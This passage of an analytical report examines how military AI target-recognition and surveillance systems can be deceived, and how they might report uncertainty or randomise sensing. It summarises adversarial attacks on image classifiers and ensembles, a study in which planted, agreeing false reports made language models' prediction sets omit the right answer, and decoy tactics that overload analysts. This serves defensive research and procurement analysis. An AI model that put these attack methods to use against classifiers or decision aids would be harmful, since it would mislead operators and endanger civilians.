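Calculated changes to the pixels can do far more harm. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 in which very small changes brought the coverage of an ordinary model's prediction sets close to zero.

Robust versions restore the guarantee by enlarging the sets. For each label, the software calculates the lowest score the label could have had if an attacker had altered the picture within a stated limit. It keeps the label if that score passes the cut-off, so an attacker who stays within the limit cannot remove a label that belonged in the set.

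The sets can become too large to use. Massena and colleagues compared two methods on ImageNet with a 90 per cent target. The older method, CAS, which relies on random noise, returned all 1,000 labels for every picture, so its sets always included the right label but gave the operator no information. Their method returned 111 labels on average and took about a hundredth of a second per picture, compared with eight seconds for CAS. The new method requires a network that limits how much a small change in the picture can affect the output. The attack in this comparison was also tiny, at 0.02 on a measure where turning a single pixel from black to white normally counts as 1.73.

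Other work has reduced the computation required. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method needs about 150 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, where earlier methods needed thousands, and *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses a single copy. Developers can also calibrate on attacked pictures. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) identifies conditions under which this keeps coverage within a chosen tolerance, and reports that adversarial training made the prediction sets smaller. Limiting some other error, such as the share of targets missed, takes more computation. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), robust control of such errors requires finding the worst case for every calibration example, which is itself a certification problem.

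A different approach comes from network intrusion detection, where an intruder controls some features of his traffic but not others. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) bases the score only on quantities that his changes cannot affect, which makes the guarantee exact. This would be hard to copy in surveillance, because an enemy controls how his launcher looks, what it emits and where it stands.

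Language models' prediction sets can omit the right answer more often when other sources contradict the models. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found this effect after showing models wrong answers attributed to peers. It was greatest where a model had been only just confident enough to include the right answer, and calibrating each model separately did not restore the target coverage. One model changed its answer 16 per cent of the time and another 76 per cent. An enemy who plants several false reports that agree with each other might have a similar effect on a system that summarises intelligence.

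### Several explanations at once

*An Algorithm for Tracking Multiple Targets* (Reid, 1979) set out multi-hypothesis tracking, which keeps several possible accounts of the whole scene rather than a set of labels for one object. If a launcher and a lorry drive into a wood and two vehicles come out, too far away to identify, they may have kept their order or swapped places. An ordinary tracker chooses the more likely account and may follow the lorry from then on. A multi-hypothesis tracker keeps both accounts, with a probability for each, until one vehicle stops and raises a missile, which identifies it as the launcher.

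The number of accounts grows quickly. Five vehicles can leave a wood in 120 orders, and after three woods there are more than 1.7 million combinations, so the software has to discard the unlikely ones. A deceiver can exploit this by making the truth look improbable early, so that the software may already have discarded the correct account when better evidence arrives. Designers can reduce this risk by making the software keep a few improbable accounts that would be dangerous if true.

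Analysts can do something similar by hand. Heuer (1999), a former CIA officer, described the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst lists the possible explanations, compares every piece of evidence with each one, and looks for evidence that contradicts an explanation. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsaesser (2004), of the research organisation MITRE, adapted the method to detect deception. They made deception one of the hypotheses and asked how likely each piece of evidence would be with and without it.

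A small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose an analyst thinks an air-defence battery is equally likely to be real or fake. The receivers would pick up a radar signal from a real battery with probability 0.8 and from a good fake with probability 0.7, so detecting one raises the chance that the battery is real from 50 to only 53 per cent. If a thermal camera would detect engine heat from a real battery with probability 0.9 and from a good fake with probability 0.2, detecting heat would raise the chance from 50 to 82 per cent. The analyst should therefore send a thermal camera before collecting more radar signals, even if many are available.

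It is less clear whether analysts benefit from the method in practice. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. There was mixed evidence that it reduced their bias towards a favoured explanation, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. The task had no active deceiver, so the study is only indirect evidence about the adapted version. The results do suggest that software should do the bookkeeping.

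### RAID against human staff

DARPA's RAID programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008, tried to automate this kind of reasoning for street fighting. According to *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015), an earlier tool, CADET, produced battle plans in 0.4 person-hours each, compared with 16 for human staff, and officers graded them about as highly (4.2 against 4.4 on a ten-point scale). But CADET did not reason about deception, a gap RAID was meant to fill. RAID had one module that estimated hidden forces and likely deceptions, and another that used those estimates to predict the enemy's moves. The second module could predict both the most likely and the most dangerous moves, with a likelihood for each.

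In the tests, experienced wargamers played insurgents in a simulated city against a commander helped by either RAID or a staff of four. The same commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with each kind of help. In the 2005 games, which included the nine feints described earlier, both sides could see every unit. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports that commanders scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If the two kinds of help were equally good, RAID would do at least that well 24 per cent of the time by chance. The average scores in the second experiment, 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, are also weak evidence of a difference. RAID was clearly better at predicting where enemy units would go, with about half the staff's average error.

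In later games, each side typically began with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the other's force. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, measured the accuracy of the estimates by drawing a circle around each supposed enemy position and widening all the circles until they contained half of the real positions. The radius needed was 76 metres or less for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for the same share of the staff's. It was 50 metres or less for 34 per cent of RAID's estimates and 10 per cent of the staff's.

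That difference is substantial, but the measure ignores the half of the enemy force that each estimate located worst. Kott and Milks acknowledge that including 60 per cent of the force instead of half could change the conclusion significantly. The staff updated their estimates only about every 15 minutes, which may have worsened their score. Kott also worked at DARPA during the programme, so the evaluation was not independent.

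A more serious weakness of the design as a test of deception is that the officers who played the enemy did not know whether they faced RAID or a human staff. This made the comparison fair, but it also prevented them from designing a deception against the software. Kott and Milks argue that the difference in performance between software and staff should stay about the same however skilled the deceiver is. This assumes that a deception affects both about equally, but an enemy who had studied RAID would look for deceptions that affected the software more. The figures also concern finding hidden fighters, which is a different task from rejecting decoys.

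### When the enemy wants doubt

A display full of possible launchers could cause the delay that ambiguity-increasing deception is often meant to produce. Attackers can also deliberately increase the doubt a system reports. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes a prediction set less useful by adding wrong labels while keeping the right one. In its tests on pictures in 100 categories, even a standard attack increased the average set of one adversarially trained model from 11 labels to 43. With the paper's own training method, the average rose from 17 to 27.

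The enemy can also use cheap decoys to overload the analysts who handle referred cases, even if the decoys fool none of them. Suppose the analysts work as a team on one case at a time and can clear 20 an hour, while 15 an hour arrive at random intervals. Under the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(20 − 15) of an hour, or 12 minutes. If decoys add four cases an hour, the average rises to 1/(20 − 19), or one hour. If they add five, the queue grows without limit.

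However, forcing the model to give a single answer would only hide the doubt from the commander. Many of the decoys would then appear as definite launchers, and a deception meant to cause delay would also cause misdirected strikes. The objection is a good reason to refer only some doubtful cases, but it does not justify hiding the doubt.

A better rule is to refer a case to an analyst only if resolving the doubt could change what someone does. In the earlier air-defence example, an armed drone would do $2 million of damage and an interceptor costs $500,000, so firing makes sense if the drone is more than 25 per cent likely to be armed. A drone that is 60 per cent likely to be armed is a doubtful case, but no analyst needs to examine it. Cases close to 25 per cent deserve attention first. The enemy can adapt by making decoys look like the cases that analysts examine, but this requires better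 decoys and some knowledge of the rule.

The system can also send a referral to another sensor before it sends it to a person, and a sudden rise in referrals from one area may reveal a deception. These measures help least when time is short. A crew with 20 seconds to judge an incoming missile can't wait for a second sensor, so its commanders have to decide beforehand how much doubt is acceptable.

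### What people do with stated doubt

All of this assumes users respond sensibly to the doubt they see. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, but people may also reject software that would help them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment that looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

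The participants were members of the public, so trained operators might behave differently. The experiment also did not focus on showing a separate confidence figure for each aircraft. Even so, the pattern suggests that a short introductory course on AI might make soldiers trust it too much.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a confidence display with 30 instructor pilots, who flew a simulator with software that diagnosed icing. Half of them saw the software's confidence as it changed, while the others knew only its overall reliability. Pilots who saw the display had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

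*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found a smaller benefit. Confidence figures helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A user can correct a doubtful answer only with information the model lacks. The pilots could feel how the aircraft responded, but an analyst who sees only the image the model analyzed may have no such information.

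The results for prediction sets are also mixed. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size and the same coverage. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Dongping Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no advantage over simpler displays for easy pictures, but the sets helped with pictures unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small. Those pictures are the closest to what an enemy would use to deceive the system, but small sets are hard to guarantee under attack.

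*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those given vaguer estimates. This caution is good if the doubt is justified, but an enemy who wants delay could exploit it.

Newer military work has paid more attention to organisations and screen design than to measured performance. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared how the US Army ran its Patriot air-defence system with how the US Navy ran Aegis. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The comparison suggests that training and doctrine affect how far crews defer to a machine, so a better display alone may not stop them from deferring too much.

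HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German defence company and a research institute, presents a mock-up of a submarine's periscope display. The software gives a nearby vessel a 28 per cent chance of being a training ship and a 20 per cent chance of being a patrol boat. A warning prompts the officer to decide, and a coloured overlay marks the part of the vessel that led to the military label. The officer recognises that part as a whaling harpoon. The designers chose this outcome, so the example is not evidence that real officers would do as well.

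The display can't make up for classes missing from the classifier. In this example, the classifier had learned 20 classes from a database of fighting ships, apparently without any whaling boats. A prediction set cannot contain a label that the developers never included, and the conformal guarantee does not apply to a vessel outside the learned classes. Here the low scores revealed the gap, but another unfamiliar boat might have looked enough like a patrol boat to get a confident military label.

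### Doubt in the law of war

That gap also matters legally. When there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions provides that the person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian.

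States differ on how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it stated that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the available information has been assessed, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* in July 2023 to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. None of these texts sets a percentage, so a supplier cannot claim that a particular confidence threshold satisfies the law.

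Under the rule, a system's possible labels must include civilian people and objects, and the system must be able to report that none of the labels fits. The doubt must also reach the person who decides. If a vehicle has a 30 per cent chance of being a lorry, which may have a civilian driver, a display that shows only "launcher" leaves out the information that would trigger the presumption.

The air-defence rule for acting under doubt does not carry over directly to ground attacks. Firing at a drone with a 25 per cent chance of being armed can make sense because a foam decoy has nobody on board. A commander is not allowed to treat a possible civilian the same way, even if the enemy has deliberately filled the area with doubtful targets. Some enemies will exploit this by disguising launchers as civilian lorries. The Protocol forbids fighters to kill, injure or capture an opponent by feigning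 civilian status, but real civilians nearby remain protected even if one side breaks this rule.

A label also needs to be verified even when the system reports high confidence in it. The school in Minab was probably on an outdated target list, and a system could have displayed that entry with complete confidence. Systems should therefore show the source and date of the information along with the probability, so that a reviewer can see when a confident label is based on old information.

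## Making sensing and deployment hard to predict

One kind of indeterminate design helps users by reporting the system's uncertainty, and the other makes it hard for the enemy to predict where, when or how the system will look. Shaoyuan Wu argued for the second kind in several December 2025 papers from EPINOVA, a company he is affiliated with.

### Wu's argument

In *From Predictive Control to Robustness*, Wu (2025) objects to judging drone warfare mainly by detection, coordination and speed, and claims in the subtitle that "indeterminacy outperforms precision" where an enemy contests surveillance.

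Wu's argument starts with the risks of sensing. Enemy receivers can pick up a radar's pulses, and a drone that circles longer to get a sharper picture gives the enemy more time to shoot it down. His longer report, *Nonlinear Uncertainty in Drone Warfare*, therefore treats sensing, communication and timing as targets in themselves. An army that tries to maximise precision may expose itself more and help the enemy adapt faster.

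Regular behaviour exposes a force further, because an enemy can learn any lasting pattern in its location, timing or radio emissions. Wu concludes that drones should vary when and where they operate. He considers perfect concealment unrealistic, so he aims to make each further gain in certainty harder for the enemy. Borrowing from investment theory, he recommends dividing a force into a portfolio of four parts: a visible presence that deters, a hidden reserve, units that move unpredictably and units that operate at unpredictable times.

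In *Dispersion as Uncertainty*, Buchholz (2025), a US Army colonel, makes a similar case for the Army. He thinks spreading units out no longer protects them well enough from AI-assisted targeting, and that they should also try to confuse the enemy's picture of them. Both men focus mainly on avoiding detection. Their advice also applies to surveillance drones, since the enemy is looking for those too, but it does not follow that unpredictable drones will identify targets better.

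### The model behind the claim

Wu (2025), in *Permanent Presence under Uncertainty*, sets out the argument as a partially observable stochastic game. This is a contest over many rounds in which neither side sees the whole situation and chance affects what happens next. The situation at time t has four parts:

S_t = (X_t, M_t, Θ_t, Ω_t)

X is where the drones are, M is their mission and tempo, Θ is the enemy's capabilities and intentions, and Ω is the environment, such as weather and terrain. Each side's observations depend on both sides' actions. For example, if the drones communicate more, they coordinate better but become easier to detect.

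The enemy's belief, b, gives a probability to every possible situation. Wu measures the enemy's uncertainty by the entropy of that belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(S) × log b(S)

Suppose the enemy thinks a drone is equally likely to be at any of eight airstrips. The entropy of his belief is then 3 bits. If he gives one airstrip a probability of one half and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, the entropy falls to 2.4 bits. If he knows where the drone is, the entropy is zero.

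A further equation describes how the enemy reduces his uncertainty about timing, σ, by spending an amount r on reconnaissance in each round:

σ_(t+1) = σ_t × e^(−κr_t) + η

Here κ is how effective the enemy's spending is, and η is the uncertainty added each round regardless of spending. Suppose he starts with an uncertainty of ten hours, his spending halves it each round, and η is one hour. His uncertainty falls to six hours, then four, then three, and eventually settles at two. In general, it settles at η / (1 − e^(−κr)). Doubling the spending lowers that level to one hour and 20 minutes, but no amount of spending can lower it below one hour.

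If η is zero, however, the enemy's uncertainty keeps halving until almost none is left. The conclusion that an enemy can't become certain therefore depends entirely on a nonzero η, which Wu assumes but does not derive. The assumption is plausible for a force that draws its take-off times at random, because past flights then reveal nothing about the next draw. But fuel, crew rest and weather limit the possible times, and a spy near the runway may see the drone leave. η would have to be measured for a particular force and enemy.

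Wu also adds the enemy's uncertainty to the value of an operation:

Value = V(D, F) − C − α × Exposure + β × H(b)

V is the benefit of operating at distance D and frequency F, C is the cost, and α and β are weights. Suppose a regular schedule scores 10 on the first three terms and leaves the enemy with no uncertainty, while a random schedule scores 7 and leaves the enemy with 3 bits of uncertainty. The random schedule is better only if β is above 1. Wu gives no method for choosing β, so anyone can make the indeterminate design score higher by setting β high enough.

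The entropy term may also count the same benefit twice. An uncertain enemy is useful mainly because he destroys fewer drones, and the formula may already count this as lower exposure. Entropy also treats all uncertainty as equally valuable. Eight equally likely hiding places leave the enemy with 3 bits of uncertainty even if they are so close together that a single salvo would hit them all.

Wu offers no data or simulation to test the equations. The model also contains no classifier, which matters more to a buyer. It describes how hard one's own drones are to find, so it can't show that a precise target-recognition model does worse than a less precise one. Unpredictable timing helps against deceptions that need warning, as when a crew covers its launcher just before the drone passes, but an inflatable launcher that fools the drone's camera will do so whenever the drone arrives.

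### A game with two sensors

A much simpler game gives a stronger argument for randomness. Suppose a drone can run only one sensor on each pass over a wood. Its thermal camera detects a launcher 90 per cent of the time and its radar 70 per cent. On each pass, the enemy can either cover the launcher's heat or interfere with the radar, which cuts the affected sensor's detection rate to 20 per cent.

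If the drone always uses the thermal camera, the enemy will learn this and spoof it, so the drone detects the launcher only 20 per cent of the time. Always using the radar gives the same result. Now suppose the operators draw lots before each pass and use the thermal camera with probability p. The chance of detection is then

- 0.2p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.5p if the enemy spoofs the thermal camera, and
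- 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p if he spoofs the radar.

The enemy will spoof whichever sensor gives the lower chance of detection, so the operators do best when the two chances are equal. This happens when p is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, and the chance of detection is then about 49 per cent whichever sensor the enemy spoofs. The enemy can't reduce it further even if he knows p.

| Operators' choice | No spoofing | Thermal spoofed | Radar spoofed | Guaranteed detection |
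|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thermal | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Always radar | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Toss a coin | 80% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Thermal 42% of the time | 78% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Both sensors on every pass | 97% | 76% | 92% | 76% |

The operators have to use the thermal camera less than half the time, even though it is the better sensor, because they lose more when it is spoofed. Spoofing the sensor they are using loses them 70 percentage points if it is the camera and 50 if it is the radar.

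Randomising provides this guarantee but lowers the detection rate from 90 to 78 per cent when nobody is deceiving the drone. It is therefore worthwhile only if the enemy spoofs a sensor on more than about 29 per cent of passes. Below that rate, the operators detect more launchers on average by always using the thermal camera, even if the enemy targets that camera every time he spoofs.

The guarantee also requires that the enemy not learn the draw in time to act on it. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls an opponent who knows the odds but not the draw an "oblivious adversary". Randomness can improve the worst case against such an opponent, but it doesn't raise average performance on data that nobody chose to be difficult. In the drone game, the enemy might hear the radar switch on, since, as Wu points out, measuring exposes the measurer. If he can then interfere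 with the radar at once, and cover the launcher whenever he hears nothing, detection falls back to 20 per cent.

The last row of the table assumes that the drone can run both sensors, that they fail independently and that either one can report a launcher. Detection is then at least 76 per cent, far better than any random choice between them. That figure ignores false alarms, and accepting either sensor's report also mistakes more decoys for launchers. Still, randomising mainly helps when there are too few sensors or passes, so a buyer should find out what a second sensor would cost before paying for a system that chooses between them at random.

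### Evidence from randomised patrols

Security agencies have used similar reasoning to schedule patrols since 2007. They derive the schedules from a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender with fewer patrols than targets sets the odds of guarding each target. The attacker studies those odds before choosing where to strike. According to *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), these games assume the worst case, an intruder who already knows everything about the patrol.

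Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at the large terminal and 1 at the small one, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the patrol guards the large terminal 75 per cent of the time and the small one otherwise, the attacker can expect 0.75 at either. Any other odds would let him expect more than that at one of the terminals.

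Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, review the main deployments, several of which they or their collaborators built. The earliest was ARMOR, at Los Angeles International Airport. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) explains that ARMOR randomised checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. The designers asked safety experts how many people an attack on each part of the airport might kill at different times of day.

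Police used ARMOR for ten years and reported a significant rise in seizures of guns and drugs after introducing it. But this compares a single airport before and after, so other changes in policing or smuggling could explain the rise. The system's main purpose was to stop terrorists, and attacks are too rare to show whether it did. A similar scheduler for US air marshals entered service in 2009. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated it independently and found it useful, but Perrault and colleagues give no figures.

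The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system schedules patrol boats, including escorts for ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. Coast Guard data confirmed that the software made patrols less predictable, as intended. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port, with no additional boats. Unpredictable patrols may have caught more offenders, or there may have been more crime.

The best test concerned fare evasion on the Los Angeles rail system. Fare evasion is common enough to count, and unlike counter-terrorism, it allowed a controlled field experiment. Over 21 days in 2013, the researchers compared their patrol schedules with the usual ones. Perrault and colleagues report that the new schedules led to significantly more captures, warnings and violations. *Human-Agent Decision-making* describes the trial as the largest field evaluation of security games, both in duration and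 number of officers.

The two kinds of schedule differed in more than randomness. An earlier version had failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, who then couldn't follow it. The team then built schedules that adjusted to such interruptions and used those in the trial. Better planning could therefore account for part of the improvement. A test of randomness alone would have compared two adjustable schedules, one predictable and one unpredictable.

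The anti-poaching trials instead tested predictions of where poachers would set snares. PAWS, a system for wildlife rangers, makes these predictions and uses game theory to plan patrols. In the first test, rangers in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda visited two seldom-patrolled areas the model had marked as likely hotspots. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 per cent of earlier months. In a later eight-month test, rangers visited 27 areas the model had rated as high or low threat, and found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-threat areas as in the low-threat ones.

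Those results show that the model could tell dangerous areas from safer ones, at least before poachers had time to react to the new patrols. But nobody compared random patrols with predictable ones, so the results are not evidence that indeterminacy outperforms precision. If anything, they show the value of accurate prediction.

The patrol studies therefore give moderate support for unpredictable schedules in police work and weaker support in war. An army can watch its opponent with satellites, intercepted radio traffic and spies, so it has a better chance of discovering the randomly drawn schedule than a fare evader who sees a few patrols on the way to work. It may also shoot at the patrol. An inspector can check a passenger's ticket, but a drone that arrives unexpectedly may still photograph a decoy and report it as real.

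*Can the U.S. Military Strengthen Deterrence by Becoming More Operationally Unpredictable?*, a 2021 summary of a RAND study for the US Army, rated irregular deployments as unlikely to improve deterrence of either Russia or China, because both could probably foresee large troop movements. The RAND team thought it more promising for the United States to demonstrate several ways of fighting, so that an enemy would have to prepare for all of them. These are expert judgements based on limited public information, and a drone's route is easier to change and conceal than a brigade's movement. But the preference for several real options is consistent with the two-sensor game, in which random choice helps only because both sensors work.

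### Models chosen at random

Designers can also randomise the software that interprets the data. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argue that this can protect classifiers from small, calculated changes to a picture. An attacker who knows a fixed classifier can work out the best attack on it. If developers retrain the classifier against that attack, a different attack becomes the best one, and the cycle repeats without end.

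Pinot and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a drawing of two groups of points and a boundary between them. The attacker can push eight points across the boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, so seven remain. They instead choose between two boundaries by tossing a coin for each point. Two of the original attacks still always succeed, while the other six and three new ones each succeed half the time. The attacker can expect 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successes.

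One theorem shows that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. It assumes that the attacker is penalised for altering pictures and doesn't randomise his own attacks. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that when both sides randomise, the game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain much by changing how it randomises.

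To test the idea, Pinot and colleagues trained one network by adversarial training and a second on pictures altered to fool the first. The system used the second network for a random 20 per cent of pictures. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, against 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered pictures it was slightly less accurate, at 80 per cent against 83.

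The improvement disappeared under a better attack. Pinot and colleagues had used an attack designed to find the change that would do the most damage on average across both networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this method can fail even when an effective attack exists. If the two networks are vulnerable to changes in different directions, the average may point between those directions and fool neither network. An attacker who targeted only one network would fool the system whenever it happened to use that network.

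Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore wrote an attack that considers the networks one at a time. Against one mixture trained by Pinot and colleagues' method, the old attack left accuracy at 61.1 per cent and the new one reduced it to 40.7. A single adversarially trained network of the same design scored 45.7, so the mixture was worse than not randomising. The same pattern held across five network designs and four image datasets, and the best way to set the odds of choosing each network was to use the first one every time.

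This doesn't refute the theorem, which guarantees that a better mixture exists but not that this training method will find it. An earlier defence that resized or shifted pictures at random had failed for a related reason. Attackers learned to calculate changes that worked across many random versions.

### When a fixed model does as well

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether three well-known defences work because of their randomness. They made a fixed version of each by reusing the same random noise for every picture. Randomised smoothing was about as robust with fixed noise once the software combined around five noisy copies, so its noise need not be secret. The fixed and random versions of a second defence also performed almost identically.

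The third, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to remove it, along with most of the attacker's changes. Under attack, it scored 88 per cent with fresh noise each time and 67 per cent when the noise stayed the same. Alternating between two noise patterns raised the score to 83 per cent, and three patterns were as good as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues reasonably stress that most of the protection comes from removing the noise, but the 21-point loss from reusing the same noise is too large to support their broader claim that fixing a defence does not weaken it.

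*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a mathematical reason why fixed versions can do well. Developers can draw a set of random numbers once, run the classifier with each and always return the majority answer. With enough draws, this fixed classifier is nearly as robust as the random one. The number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks, so squaring the number of attacks only doubles the draws. The fixed classifier also always gives the same picture the same label, which is desirable in critical decisions.

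Lucas and colleagues also found that randomness can help an attacker who gets more than one try. A fixed classifier that rejects an altered picture once will always reject it. A classifier that randomises independently on each attempt, and rejects the picture 90 per cent of the time, has only a 35 per cent chance of rejecting it ten times in a row.

Over repeated surveillance passes, randomness in the detection model tends to help against concealment and hurt against decoys, as long as the random effects vary from pass to pass. Suppose a drone passes an inflatable launcher ten times and a single alarm is enough to order a strike. If a randomised model has a 10 per cent chance of accepting the decoy on each pass, the enemy has a 65 per cent chance of fooling it at least once. If the launcher is instead real and its camouflage hides it 90 per cent of the time, the model has the same 65 per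 cent chance of finding it at least once, while a fixed model that the camouflage defeats may miss it on all ten passes.

Random alarm thresholds are more promising. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), the defender's best policy is to vary the threshold at random, using calculated odds. This could help with the problem Simpson described, in which an army learns how many transport flights trigger an alarm and stays just below that number. If the threshold is always ten flights, the army can safely send nine. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from six to 14, nine flights will trigger an alarm 44 per cent of the time, even if the army knows the odds. The drawback is more false alarms, since an innocent day with seven flights would now trigger one 22 per cent of the time.

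The 2016 paper acknowledges doubts about whether real players follow such calculated odds. People trying to choose at random tend to avoid repeating themselves, which creates a pattern, so operators should have a machine make the random choices.

### What unpredictability costs

An unpredictable force is harder for its own side to coordinate. An artillery unit that plans an attack for dawn needs to know whether a drone will be overhead, and friendly air defences need to know which drones to expect. The enemy might also get the schedule from anyone who learns it. Wu accepts that irregular operations reduce efficiency, and RAND warns that unpredictable deployments can be expensive and may reduce readiness. One compromise is to prepare ten workable schedules in advance and draw one at random each day. An enemy who knows all ten still faces more than 3 bits of uncertainty about which is in use,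 and commanders need to plan for only ten possibilities.

Random software also complicates accountability. If a model labels a vehicle "launcher" on one run and "lorry" on the next, an investigator who reruns it after a strike may not get the label the commander saw. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which shows when such classifiers resist people who try to game them, notes that existing regulations may restrict their use in some fields. Wu proposes building audits into the design and keeping a traceable chain of human responsibility. The system should at least record each random draw with the image and the label, and protect those records from the enemy.

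Recording which model was randomly picked makes the decision traceable, but it doesn't justify letting chance decide whether someone treats a vehicle as a target. If two models disagree about a vehicle, the disagreement is a reason for doubt, and a system that picks one model at random hides that disagreement from the user. The main practical argument for picking one is that running both takes more computing power, but the extra computation is usually worthwhile for a decision about a strike. Randomness is easier to defend in the choice of routes, times and sensors.

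A force designed to be impossible to locate also complicates arms control, because it can't easily let inspectors count weapons at known sites, as they have traditionally done. Wu acknowledges that openness could make such a force less likely to survive. He suggests basing verification on how a state manages its systems instead of on fixed inventories. It is unclear how an inspector could confirm from procedures alone that a state had no more weapons than it declared.

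In a crisis, an opponent may also mistake a random change for preparations to attack. Suppose he puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 1,000 and believes that a surge of drones would certainly accompany it. If surges never happen otherwise, he should conclude from a surge that an attack has begun. If a random schedule also produces surges on 5 per cent of ordinary days, a surge should raise his estimate to only about 2 per cent.

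That lower figure assumes that the opponent knows about the random schedule and believes in it. Otherwise, the first random surge could provoke him to strike. Even if he believes in the schedule, he knows that any surge could be the start of a real attack, so he may keep his own forces on constant alert. If he fears losing his nuclear weapons, even a 2 per cent chance of attack may be too high to ignore. Wu proposes controls on the risk of miscalculation and norms for managing signals. RAND notes that the activities behind unpredictability need not all be secret. A state could therefore announce that its patrols vary while keeping each day's random draw secret. It could also exclude flights near an opponent's nuclear forces from the random schedule.

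## Comparing designs before adoption and monitoring them afterwards

Extra sensors, random routes and reports of uncertainty all have drawbacks when nobody is trying to deceive the system. A buyer has to weigh those drawbacks against protection that may never be needed, without knowing how often the enemy will use decoys. Decision theorists have several rules for this kind of choice, which can favour different designs.

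To apply them to the launcher example, the buyer first has to set a penalty for each kind of error and for human review. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a missed launcher, 1 for a strike on a false target and 0.1 for a human review. The buyer then compares the confident model from that example with a model that refers doubtful cases to reviewers.

| Design | Situation | Launchers missed | False targets struck | Reviews | Loss |
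|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | No decoys | 5 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Confident | 100 decoys | 5 | 85 | 0 | 110 |
| Referring | No decoys | 3 | 2 | 200 | 37 |
| Referring | 100 decoys | 3 | 20 | 300 | 65 |

### Expected loss, worst case and regret

The expected-loss rule weights each loss by its probability. If the chance of meeting decoys is p, the confident model's expected loss is 30 + 80p and the referring model's is 37 + 28p. The referring model therefore has the lower expected loss when p is above 7/52, or about 13 per cent. The buyer only needs to judge whether the chance of decoys is above or below that threshold.

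The rule assumes that p is the same whichever design the buyer picks, which is doubtful when an enemy decides whether to use decoys. Decoys add 80 to the confident model's loss but only 28 to the referring model's. If setting them out is worthwhile to the enemy only when they add more than 50 to the loss, he will use them only against the confident model. The buyer should then compare a loss of 110 for the confident model with 37 for the referring model, which makes the referring model clearly better.

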